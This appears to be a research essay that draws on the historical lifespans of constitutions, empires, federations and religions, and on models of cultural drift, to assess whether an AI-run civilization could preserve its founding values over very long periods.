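For thousands of years people have tried to make their values outlast them by founding states and churches and writing constitutions. None of these institutions had anything like the stored minds that an AI-run civilization could consult, so we can't determine from human history what such a civilization could do. History does show how often long-lived institutions fail and what usually ends them.

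### Constitutions, empires and states

A national constitution is the nearest human equivalent to a civilization's founding record. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) catalogues 792 constitutional systems that came into force in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. It uses survival analysis, which treats a constitution still in force as having lasted at least as long as its current age, so that including it doesn't distort the average. The paper counts a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure.

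Half of the constitutions had ended by the age of 18, and only 19 per cent were expected to last 50 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same three scholars, puts the halfway point at 19 years. Western European constitutions typically lasted 32 years and African ones about 10. The risk of a constitution ending peaked at around 10 years and again at around 35, and constitutions started to become more durable only as they approached 50.

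Ease of amendment was the strongest protection. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easily each constitution could be amended from the procedures it set out. Constitutions one standard deviation above the average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for those one standard deviation below. Norway's constitution has lasted two centuries, while only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted have lasted even one century. Ginsburg and Melton, in a study reported by The Local, attribute its survival to how easily Norwegians can amend it. A constitution's age is therefore a poor guide to the stability of its values, since the constitutions that last longest tend to be those that people can easily change.

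Empires last longer than constitutions. Samuel Arbesman's 2011 study of 41 ancient empires found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, which means that an empire's risk of ending in any given year did not depend on its age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined 168 empires from the past five thousand years and also found an exponential pattern, with a mean lifetime of 298 years and a median of 210.

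Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 pre-modern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply with age for about two centuries, then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second database, Seshat, with 291 polities.

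Neither result is secure. Ciliberti's statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential curve, but he had fitted the curve to the same data, which makes the test easier to pass. Scheffer's group may have too few short-lived states in its data, because historians are most likely to miss these. The group's main database, which Kemp compiled and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), also includes a state only if its institutions could function without relying on a charismatic ruler. This rule would exclude some conquerors' realms that fell apart when the conqueror died. Leaving out short-lived states makes young states look safer than they were, and could produce at least part of the apparent rise in risk with age.

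The databases also differ on which states lasted longest. Kemp dropped 30 polities because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain, and two of them, Elam and Venice, are among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires. Kemp also warns that an "ending" can mean anything from total collapse to a change of ruling elite, such as a new Chinese dynasty. Someone studying values would want to treat these cases very differently.

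### How far this is from a million years

If an institution faces a constant yearly risk *h* of failing, its chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−hT). For an even chance of lasting a million years, *h* has to be ln 2 divided by 1,000,000, or about one in 1.4 million.

Human institutions have faced far higher risks. The reign of a Chinese emperor may be the shortest-lived institution with a long record. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years.

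| Institution | Half had ended after | Average yearly risk until then | Reduction needed for an even chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese emperor's reign | 10 years | 6.7% | About 100,000-fold |
| National constitution | 18 years | 3.8% | About 55,000-fold |
| Empire | 210 years | 0.33% | About 4,800-fold |

Given Ciliberti's average lifetime for empires, an empire has about a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about three chances in a quadrillion of lasting ten thousand.

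The few institutions that have lasted much longer are less reassuring than they seem. The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old, but an institution with a yearly risk of 1 in 670 would have a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long, and that risk is still about 2,000 times too high. The Church is also used as an example only because it lasted. Manichaeism also had a central leadership, and its followers once ranged from the Roman Empire to China, but it died out centuries ago and rarely appears in discussions of durable institutions.

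Human history is too short to close this gap. Being 95 per cent confident that a type of institution had a low enough risk of failure would require observing more than four million institution-years without a single failure. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, and all of them ended. Anyone who argues that an AI-run order could last a million years therefore has to show that the causes of past failures would no longer operate.

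### Do federations last longer than unitary states?

The long-run data barely cover federations. Ciliberti defines an empire as a ruling polity with subordinate ones, unlike a federal state, whose parts are supposed to be equal. Kemp leaves out city-states, which formed many of history's leagues. P2P Foundation's *Why Do Confederations Survive Longer and Better than States* fairly criticizes this omission and claims that many confederations have outlived centralized states by a factor of two to five. That claim is much weaker than the criticism, because it comes from an advocate and measures survival partly by a people's identity and sustainability, so a confederation could count as surviving after its government had ended.

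The evidence for modern countries is better, and it mostly favours unitary states. *Federalism as Compared to What*, a review of cross-national research, concludes that unitary states outperform federal ones on almost every measure of government performance and citizen well-being. One study it covers, by John Gerring and colleagues, compared more than seventy countries on eight measures, including bureaucratic quality, income per person and infant mortality. Another, by Erik Wibbels and colleagues, found that federal systems were worse at containing the instability that comes with ethnic division and regional inequality.

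However, Gerring's group combined unitary government with proportional representation and strong parties in a single category, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused the results. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Wibbels suggests that federal constitutions tend to appear where regions are already very unequal, because regional elites want protection from a national majority. If so, those countries would have been harder to govern under any constitution. Low infant mortality is also a sign of a competent government, which may be good or bad at keeping its founders' values.

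In *For Ukraine and Iraq, the Case for Ethnofederalism* (The Global Observatory, 2014), Liam Anderson counted 41 federations since 1945 that gave ethnic groups their own regions. Only ten had failed, and none of those was a democracy when it failed, with the partial exception of Serbia and Montenegro. In *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict* (2016), he concluded that where such federations failed, generally no other arrangement could plausibly have succeeded, and that most of those that survived did so where other arrangements had already failed. Judgments about what could have worked are hard to check, but comparing survival rates alone is unfair to federations if countries mainly adopt federalism when they are already in danger of breaking apart.

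### Why federations centralize or break up

A federation can become much less federal without collapsing. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American national government could not raise taxes or remove trade barriers between the states, and the constitution that replaced the Articles gave it much more power. The new constitution is hard to amend because three-quarters of the states must agree. Elkins and colleagues note that when a constitution is hard to amend, there is pressure to change it through the courts instead. They cite the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's account of the 1930s, when the Supreme Court came to accept much wider federal power over the economy. The states kept their governments and most of the text stayed the same, but the national government gained a great deal of power relative to the states.

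Switzerland's cantons had been a loose league for centuries when French armies imposed a unitary republic on them in 1798. It lasted only five years. In 1847 the cantons fought a brief civil war over a separate alliance of Catholic cantons, and the winners wrote the federal constitution of 1848, which centralized the country. The cantons have kept wide powers since then, but in 1990 the federal court overruled an old value of Appenzell Innerrhoden by making it admit women to cantonal votes. It was the last canton to exclude them, and most Swiss now endorse the change.

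The Dutch Republic stayed decentralized for two centuries. Its seven provinces needed unanimity for major decisions, though Holland paid more than half of the common costs and so had far more influence. The republic fell when revolutionary France invaded in 1795. Dutch reformers blamed the old system for their country's weakness and adopted a unitary constitution in 1798. In their founding treaty of 1579, the provinces had promised that nobody would be persecuted for their religion. The authorities applied this unevenly, and for long periods they banned Catholics from worshipping in public, but freedom of conscience survived after the federation ended.

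The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. In *Divided We Stand*, the political scientist Hale argues that ethnic federations are most at risk when one region dwarfs the others. He calls a region dominant if it has a majority of the population, or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than the next region's. The leaders of such a region can claim to speak for the people with as much authority as the central government, and have the officials and resources to act on the claim. Smaller members doubt the centre's promises because the large region might force the centre to break them. The people of the large region can also easily imagine a country without the other regions. Russia had more than half of the Soviet population, and after the elections of 1990 its government became the main rival to the Soviet one.

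Hale examined every ethnic federation since the Second World War and found that all those that collapsed had a dominant region. Only seven collapsed, however, and Yugoslavia met his threshold narrowly, with Serbia at 42 per cent of the population and Croatia at 20. The breakup of Serbia and Montenegro in 2006 added a little support for the theory, since it was perhaps the most lopsided federation in the world and Hale had listed it among the survivors in 2004. His most useful case is Nigeria, because it changed its structure and remained the same country. Its first federal republic, in which the Northern region had a majority of the people, ended in the Biafran civil war. Later republics divided the country into many smaller states. Soldiers overthrew two of those republics, but the country did not break up.

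A federation can survive with a dominant member, as Belgium has, even though more than half of all Belgians live in Flanders. More generally, survival may depend on the balance of power between the centre and the regions. Anderson and Costa (2016), in *Survival of the Fittest*, found that ethnic autonomy arrangements were more likely to survive when neither side had too much bargaining power.

Balance would be hard to maintain among AI members that can copy themselves, because one region could become dominant in weeks. Writing equality into software would not be enough to prevent this. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes online organizations whose members vote with digital tokens under rules that run as code. The designers meant to disperse power, but anyone who accumulates enough tokens can take control without breaking a rule.

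### When the institution survives and the values don't

All of these studies measure how long organizations or documents last, which can be a poor proxy for how long values last. Elkins and colleagues give examples of error in both directions. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844 under what they describe as a consistently authoritarian pattern of rule. Colombia changed regimes several times under one constitution. Chile still uses the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship commissioned in 1980, though democratic governments have amended it heavily.

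They also measured how much a constitution's text changes when it is replaced. Across 92 features, new constitutions correlated with their predecessors at 0.53, compared with 0.98 for constitutions before and after a year of amendments. So replacement usually makes a real difference to the text, but much of the old document tends to return. Much also carried over between Chinese dynasties. Nearly every dynasty in the thirteen centuries before 1905 chose officials by examining them on the Confucian classics, even though a database of states would record each change of dynasty as the end of a state.

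### Three religious traditions

Religions have kept explicit values longer than any state, and they have organized authority in very different ways. The Catholic Church has a single teaching authority. Rabbinic Judaism has a shared body of texts and law, but since late antiquity no court has had undisputed authority over all Jews. Protestants rejected Rome's authority in the sixteenth century and have been dividing into separate churches ever since. All three inherited rules against lending at interest, so their treatment of it makes a good comparison.

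The medieval Church treated usury, which meant charging for a loan, as a grave sin. A council in 1179 denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial, and another in 1311–12 declared it heresy to insist that usury was not sinful. In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV was still teaching that a lender may not profit from a loan as such, though he allowed other grounds for payment, such as compensation for a loss. From 1830 Rome told confessors not to trouble people who charged the legal rate of interest, and the Church's legal code of 1917 permitted it outright.

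It is hard to say whether the value itself changed. In *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957), the legal historian John Noonan argued that the central doctrine, which forbids profit on a loan without a just title, had survived intact, and that the Church had only come to recognize more titles as just. But in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005), he treated usury as one of several moral teachings that had changed. A bishop from 1179 was mainly worried about the exploitation of people in need, so if he learned how modern banking works, he might accept a savings account but would be less likely to accept a payday loan.

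Rabbis, who had no pope, also found a way to permit lending for profit. The Torah forbids Jews to charge each other interest, and no rabbinic authority has repealed the ban, but rabbis developed a contract, the *heter iska*, which treats the lender as an investor who shares in the borrower's profits. Israeli banks use it today. Among Protestants, Luther denounced usury while Calvin, in 1545, accepted moderate interest in some circumstances, and most churches eventually followed Calvin. All three structures faced much the same economic pressure, and lending for profit became accepted under each. Catholics and Jews kept the wording of the prohibition and reinterpreted it, much as American judges reinterpreted the Reconstruction amendments.

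Religious liberty separates Catholics from Protestants more clearly. Pope Gregory XVI condemned liberty of conscience in 1832, and Pius IX did so again in 1864. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared, by 2,308 votes to 70, that every person has a right to religious freedom. The Council said that it left traditional teaching about people's duty towards the true religion untouched, but Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre and his followers regarded the declaration as a plain reversal and later broke with Rome over this and other changes. Nearly everyone else accepted it, so a single authority that had long held one position moved almost the whole Church at once.

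Protestants disagreed about religious persecution from early on. Calvin's Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553, and the Protestant scholar Sebastian Castellio condemned the execution within a year. In 1612 the English Baptist Thomas Helwys argued that the king had no authority over anyone's religion, including that of Jews and Muslims. Massachusetts hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661, while neighbouring Rhode Island, which the dissident minister Roger Williams had founded, let them live in peace. Some Protestants therefore supported religious freedom about 350 years before Rome adopted it in 1965, and kept the value alive while larger churches were persecuting people.

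Dividing an institution protected bad values just as well as good ones. White Baptists in the American South formed their own convention in 1845 because northern Baptists would not appoint slaveholders as missionaries, and the convention did not apologize for its defence of slavery until 1995.

Rabbinic Judaism is more instructive about handling disagreement than about religious liberty, because rabbis rarely controlled a state that could persecute anyone. The Mishnah, its earliest major legal text, records many rejected opinions, and one explanation in the text is that a later court might want to rely on them. Communities could also differ on serious matters. European rabbis banned polygamy around the year 1000, but some Jewish communities in Yemen permitted it into the twentieth century. A shared text, a common way of arguing about it, and the hostility of their neighbours all helped hold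 these communities together, but it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

The comparison suggests that a single authority affects when values change and how many people change together more than whether they change. However, three traditions are far too few to isolate the effect of structure, and all three survived. The comparison leaves out traditions that died out, such as that of the Sadducees, a priestly party with its own reading of Jewish law, which disappeared after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE.

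### Values that outlast the institutions behind them

Economic historians have found signs that values can also survive without an institution to maintain them. In *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2016), Sascha Becker and colleagues compared people on either side of the old Habsburg border within five present-day countries. Nearly a century after the empire fell, those on the formerly Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to pay bribes. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that anti-Jewish violence in the 1920s was more likely in German towns where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death. The link was weaker in towns with a long history of trade.

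Strong institutions may also weaken people's own values. Sara Lowes and colleagues (2017) studied the Kuba Kingdom, a centralized state founded in the seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. In experiments with money at stake, descendants of people who had lived inside the kingdom broke the rules more often than descendants of their neighbours outside it. One explanation is that parents put less effort into teaching honesty when the state punished cheats. If that is right, an order that relies on surveillance and enforcement could have few members who still hold its values when the enforcement stops.

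The statistics behind much of this literature are in doubt. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly pointed out that neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so two hundred nearby towns aren't two hundred independent observations. Studies that treat them as independent can find strong links between the past and the present where there are none. Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with random noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of them, the noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

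High statistical significance in this field therefore deserves little trust unless the researchers have ruled out the problem, though values may still persist. Even a flawless study of this kind is limited because it compares places with each other. If two regions both become far more tolerant over six centuries while the gap between them stays the same, the data will show persistence even though neither region has kept its original values.

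### Which causes of failure would still act on an AI-run order?

Forethought's paper on lock-in lists four main causes of instability in states: outside intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. It argues that AI could remove or weaken all four. The strength of this argument depends on the cause and on whether the civilization is unified.

Conquest is the easiest threat to dismiss for a unified civilization. The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies overthrew it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before the Allies defeated it. A unified civilization would have no rivals to invade it, at least until it met aliens. Members of a federation would still have to worry about each other, and would depend on their common institutions to keep the peace.

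Outsiders can also destabilize a state just by existing. The paper cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer societies were visibly richer and happier. Elkins and colleagues found that a country was more likely to replace its constitution when its neighbours had just replaced theirs. A unified civilization would lack this influence and so be more stable. But the disillusioned party members had learned something true, so their change of mind looks more like endorsed change than drift.

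Making rulers ageless may lengthen their reigns less than expected. Haywood and colleagues found that the risk of a Chinese emperor's reign ending stayed constant however long the emperor had ruled, whereas it would have risen if old age had been the main cause. Ageless rulers would still face plots, wars and their own mistakes. But each new ruler brings new values, and an AI that never hands over power avoids this. A federation whose members replaced their AI systems at different times would still have successions, though only in one place at a time.

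New technology has changed values by changing who prospers. Agriculture probably favoured societies that accepted hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Forethought expects technology to stop changing values in this way once a civilization has invented everything important, or earlier if one coalition is so dominant that no invention could let a rival overtake it. A dominant coalition's founding document can still become outdated. Germany's constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

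Other causes have little to do with human mortality or disloyalty. Scheffer's group suggests that environmental damage and growing inequality may have made old states fragile, and an AI-run economy could produce both. Ciliberti suspects that large empires tended to fall to rare shocks such as massive invasions or climate crises. Backups and spare capacity would help with some of these shocks, but an institution that has to last a million years will face much rarer ones than any in the historical record.

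The remaining danger is rebellion. If loyal AI systems did every essential job, the army could not mutiny and officials could not refuse orders. But constitutions have worked because people could disobey. Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious executive, whom courts have no force of their own to stop. In their account, a constitution survives because it defines what counts as a violation, so citizens and elites can each expect the others to resist one. The executive foresees this resistance and stays within the limits. A political order whose workforce always obeys loses that restraint along with the danger of a coup, and its values then depend on the intentions of whoever can instruct or retrain the AI systems. A federation could keep some of the restraint if its members ran AI systems that the centre could neither command nor alter, but those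 systems would also give the members the means to break the federation up.

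## How do values change in one merged culture and in many separate ones?

Values can change by chance, even without conquest, rebellion or extinction, because people learn their values from those around them and luck affects who learns from whom. In the early twentieth century, biologists worked out how chance changes the genes in a population, and researchers studying culture later borrowed their mathematics. The same mathematics can show whether one large culture or several small ones would lose a value sooner, though the answer depends on what counts as losing it.

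### Random drift in one group and in ten

Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* describes the standard model, which is deliberately crude. Each of *N* people holds one version of a trait, and in every generation each person copies the version held by someone chosen at random. No version is more attractive than any other, so versions become more or less common only by chance, a process called random drift.

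Suppose a share *p* of the group holds some value. The next generation makes *N* independent picks, each with probability *p* of landing on a holder. The expected share is therefore still *p*, and the variance of the new share is

Variance = p(1 − p)/N

This is the same sampling error a pollster faces. In a merged group of 10,000 people, half of whom hold the value, the variance is 0.000025, so the share typically moves by half a percentage point in a generation. In a group of 1,000, the variance is ten times as large, and the share typically moves by 1.6 points.

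If the 10,000 people are split into ten isolated groups of 1,000, each group drifts faster than the merged one would, but the groups drift independently, so their movements partly cancel out. Averaging ten independent numbers divides the variance by ten, so the average share at first drifts exactly as fast as it would in the merged group. Later it drifts more slowly, because a group that has become unanimous stops drifting.

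In the long run, a group that never takes in new values drifts until all its members agree. Because the expected share holding a value never changes, the chance that they all end up holding it equals the share who held it at the start. A merged group that starts evenly divided therefore loses the value half the time. If ten isolated groups each start evenly divided, the chance that all of them lose it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance that all ten keep it is the same, and on average five groups keep it.

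| Share holding the value at first | Merged group loses it | All ten isolated groups lose it | All ten isolated groups keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |

Splitting a population into isolated groups makes a value less likely to disappear entirely, but also less likely to spread to everyone. If a tenth of the population believes that slavery is acceptable, a merged group eventually drops the belief nine times in ten, while ten isolated groups all drop it only about a third of the time. The expected number of people who end up holding the belief is the same either way.

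The benefit of isolation also takes a long time to appear. An evenly divided group needs about 1.4*N* generations on average to become unanimous, which is 14,000 generations for the merged group and 1,400 for each small one. After 1,000 generations, the merged group almost certainly still contains both versions, while about two of the ten small groups will have lost the value, about two will hold it unanimously, and the rest will still be divided. At 25 years a generation, 14,000 generations is 350,000 years. But a generation in this model is one round of copying, and AI systems that copied each other daily would complete 14,000 rounds in 38 years.

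### How much contact it takes to merge separate cultures

Members of a federation would presumably talk to each other, so they wouldn't be completely isolated. The biologist Sewall Wright's island model adds contact between groups. In each generation, a fraction *m* of every group copies someone from another group, and the rest copy someone from their own.

The usual measure of how different the groups have become is *F*, the variance between their shares divided by the largest variance possible for that overall share. *F* is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if every group is unanimous but some disagree with others. With *d* groups, as long as both versions survive, *F* settles near

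F ≈ 1 / (1 + 2Nm × (d/(d − 1))²)

*Nm* is the number of people in each group who copy an outsider in a generation. Group size has no separate effect, because a larger group drifts more slowly and so needs a proportionately smaller fraction of its members to copy outsiders to stay similar to the other groups.

| People per group who copy an outsider | *F* for ten groups | Time until all ten agree, compared with one merged group |
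|---|---|---|
| One every ten generations | 0.80 | About 5 times as long |
| One every generation | 0.29 | About 1.4 times as long |
| Ten every generation | 0.04 | About the same |

In groups of 1,000, ten people is only 1 per cent, so a very small amount of copying can turn ten cultures into something close to one. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a model of how populations combine each other's tools, has a similar threshold. Its three populations stayed culturally distinct when they exchanged migrants with a probability of 0.0004, but came to resemble a single large population at 0.04.

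Contact also changes the long-run odds, because groups that keep copying each other, however seldom, eventually all agree. The chance that they agree on dropping an evenly held value then returns to one half. The one-in-a-thousand figure applies only to groups that never copy each other. A loosely connected federation gains time, up to five times as much in the table, but not permanent safety.

A value that has died out can return if someone rereads an old book and is persuaded by it. The model does not include such revivals, which might be common in a civilization with good archives.

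### People don't copy at random

Some ideas are more appealing than others. People have practised bloodletting, divination and sorcery for centuries, although these use up resources and don't work. In an experiment, Saral, Singh and colleagues had participants pass solutions to a problem down a chain, and found that useless and wasteful solutions could develop and persist because people found them appealing.

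Even a slight bias in copying can matter more than chance, and it matters most in large groups. Suppose that people are 0.1 per cent less likely to copy holders of a value than to copy anyone else. The standard formula for the chance that the value takes over a group is

u = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where *s* is the advantage in being copied, here −0.001. For an evenly divided group of 10,000, *u* is about 1 in 22,000, so the value is practically certain to disappear. For a group of 1,000 it is 27 per cent. Ten isolated groups would therefore all lose the value only about 4 per cent of the time. In small groups, luck often swamps a slight disadvantage, so unfashionable values last longer there.

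The same thing happens if a sound argument makes a better value 0.1 per cent more likely to spread. The merged group almost always adopts the value, while each isolated group has a 27 per cent chance of not adopting it. A merged culture therefore follows any consistent pressure on its values more reliably than isolated groups do. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the pressure comes from reflection or from something like fashion.

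Conformity counteracts the effect of contact between groups. If people tend to adopt whatever most of their neighbours do, newcomers' values rarely catch on, and groups can stay distinct despite a lot of migration.

Designed minds may hardly drift at random. The variance in the model comes from people choosing whom to copy, and an AI restored from a stored original makes no such choice. An AI civilization could still drift on questions that its founding record leaves open, where its systems learn from one another. That drift would depend on the number of independent sources of values, which may be much smaller than the number of minds. A billion copies of one model that all receive the same update count as one source. If a federation had ten members, each running a single model and copying its values from a member chosen at random, *N* would be 10, and the share holding a value that half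 the members started with would typically change by 16 percentage points in a single round.

### Experiments on partly connected groups

The mathematics so far is about losing values, but experiments on connectedness have mostly tested how well groups discover things, which has more to do with endorsed change. The best known of these experiments, reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), divided 144 students recruited in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time.

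Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, and each began a separate line of development. Players could improve either line three times on its own. To get further, they had to combine the third new ingredient from each line.

In half of the groups, every player saw the other five players' results after each turn. The researchers split each of the other groups into three pairs. For the first 36 turns, these players saw only their partner's results. After that, they took turns visiting another pair for three turns before returning to their own partner.

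None of the 12 fully connected groups found both ingredients they needed. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both and combined them. If the two arrangements were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups were ahead early on. Their members copied each other's successes quickly, usually within two turns, so everyone ended up pursuing the same line of remedies. On average, these groups stopped improving on their best remedy by turn 35.

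Five of the partly connected groups still failed. In three of them, all three pairs happened to choose the same line, so they had nothing to combine. In two groups, pairs that had started on different lines abandoned the less rewarding one once they saw what the others were doing. Derex and Boyd also point out that players could learn a new recipe just by reading it. When skills are hard to learn, small isolated groups are more likely to lose what they already have.

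An earlier experiment by the same pair, *The Foundations of the Human Cultural Niche* (2015), also found faster progress in partly connected groups than in fully connected ones of the same size. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, built a model in which an intermediate amount of fragmentation worked best. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2012 that better-connected groups did better at a difficult search task. Derex and Boyd attribute this to the task, in which players searched a map and could jump to any point at any time, so a group stuck in a bad place could escape with one lucky guess. In Derex and Boyd's own task, each discovery depended on earlier ones.

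Like the remedies in the experiment, some moral views seem to depend on earlier ones. It is hard to imagine people arguing for universal suffrage before they had accepted that ordinary people's interests count in politics. But the students could see a score for every remedy, and values have no such score. A federation whose members explore different ways of life would therefore benefit from the experiment's mechanism only if its members could recognize a better value when they saw one.

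The game of Go, where the choice of opening is partly a matter of style, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found that after the Second World War, play was most diverse when players belonged to many small communities. Diversity fell as they came together in fewer, larger groups, first through international competition and then on the internet. It was also low in the most recent era, when players could study with superhuman AI. Some of that last decline may be due to learning, since AI gives players a good way to find out which openings are weak.

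### Skill loss in Tasmania and the effect of numbers

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that over roughly the next 8,000 years the islanders lost a series of valuable skills, probably including making bone tools and warm clothing, because too few people were left to learn from one another.

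In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most learners fall short by an amount that depends on how hard the skill is, α. Luck and experiment spread their results out by an amount β, so a few learners may match or beat the expert. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. Average skill changes in each generation by

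Change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If a skill is hard enough that α is eight times β, a population needs about 1,700 people to maintain it. A merged group of 10,000 would keep getting better at it, while ten isolated groups of 1,000 would all get worse and lose it, because each has the same shortage of good teachers. Under random drift, by contrast, ten isolated groups almost never all lose the same thing.

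Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments by four research groups that support an effect of group size. In the earliest, reported in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Designs in the larger groups were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment for a 2018 replication project and got a significant result in the same direction.

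But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper planes and got the opposite result. Each participant learned from one, two or four predecessors, and the planes flew further over time only when there was one predecessor. Derex and Mesoudi object that this wasn't a fair test of Henrich's model, in which learners choose whom to copy, because Fay's participants had to spend 90 seconds on each demonstrator, good or bad, in random order. The objection is reasonable, but many of the supporting experiments departed from the model too. Most of them let people combine ideas from several demonstrators, which Henrich's learners never do.

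The Tasmanian case is still in dispute. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the islanders' technology was adequate for the life they led, and Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). Ten years later Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the wider theory, and Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered them in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). If Tasmanians stopped making bone tools because they no longer had much use for them, they made a sensible decision and lost nothing they would have wanted to keep. This may be impossible to settle, because archaeologists have the tools but no record of why people stopped making them.

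Comparisons of many societies have not settled the question either. Some find that larger populations have more complex toolkits, and others find no relationship. Defenders of the theory say that the studies that found no relationship treat societies as isolated when they were in contact with their neighbours, and that the number of people who share information is what matters. They may be right, but that number is very hard to measure for past societies, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

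Languages offer a rough test of whether small populations change faster than large ones, because linguists can count the words a language has gained or lost since it split from a sister language. In 2015, Lindell Bromham and colleagues compared 20 Polynesian languages and found that larger populations gained words faster while smaller ones lost words faster. In 2018, Simon Greenhill, Bromham and others compared 153 pairs of languages from three of the world's largest language families. Indo-European languages with fewer speakers also lost words faster, but neither of the other two families showed a significant pattern.

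A study of folk tales likewise found no sign that larger populations tell more complex ones. Derex and Mesoudi don't count this against the theory, because it applies to things like fishing nets, where a more complex design usually works better, and a tale doesn't need more parts. Values seem more like folk tales than fishing nets. People can easily see which neighbour catches the most fish, but it is much harder to see which one has the best values, so the strongest evidence about population size and connectedness is probably the least informative about values.

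### Hanson's cultural drift

In 2018 Robin Hanson argued that values have been drifting throughout history in what looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit. He expected them to drift faster whenever society changed faster. He thought this was possibly lamentable but that nobody could do much about it for now, and that a world government to prevent it would be too hard and dangerous to attempt.

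More recently he has come to think the problem is worse, and that values may be changing in ways that will eventually destroy the cultures that hold them. He calls this cultural drift. The term covers more than random drift. As he explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, it includes every change that comes neither from selection nor from a response that selection built into us long ago. Some of these changes are quite predictable, such as people becoming less self-disciplined once a lack of discipline no longer leaves them poor.

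Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving a car, where staying on the road depends on how fast the road bends and how well the driver can see and steer. Four things determine whether cultures stay suited to their circumstances, and in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he compares those four things in 1700 and now.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each | A hundred or two national cultures, under one global elite culture |
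| Selection | Strong: war, famine and disease finished off cultures that went wrong | Weak: cultures are rich and at peace, and rarely die |
| Change in circumstances | The world economy doubled in about a thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty |
| Change from within | Slow: people tried to do as their parents had done | Fast: activists and youth movements set out to change culture |

Hanson worries about norms that a society enforces on everyone, because these can improve only if societies with different norms do better or worse. He isn't worried about things that individuals or firms can vary for themselves, such as technology and business practices, which are improving at record rates because people can try new ones and drop those that fail. He compares this to biology, where the features that define a species can't vary much within it, and so evolve mainly through some species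 outlasting others. Fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rainforests hold many small species, and he says that more of today's life descends from species in these habitats than from those in large, uniform ones. When his interviewer asked how large the difference was, Hanson said it was substantial but that he would have to go back to the papers.

In *Our Big Oops* he projects that, under the global monoculture, world population and the economy will soon peak and then decline, and innovation will slow to a stop. Small, insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim, would inherit the world after a few centuries, build a rich monoculture of their own, and go wrong in the same way. There are about 400,000 Amish. If their population doubled every 20 years, it would reach 8 billion in a little under 290 years.

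A unified AI civilization would be the extreme case of Hanson's concern, with only one culture and no rival to replace it. But his argument needs all four conditions, and a civilization that could keep its values fixed, as Forethought thinks possible, would lack one of them, change from within. Its values could still become unsuited to new circumstances, and no other culture would be trying alternatives.

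A federation would not avoid much of the problem either. When the interviewer suggested that some deep differences between cultures survive, Hanson answered that even ten varieties would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands. A federation that protected its members from war and famine would also protect them from selection, so a member with disastrous values might survive indefinitely. The shared floor is also, by definition, the same everywhere. Hanson thinks that dividing the world into many insular, deeply different groups would help, but that it would be very hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation.

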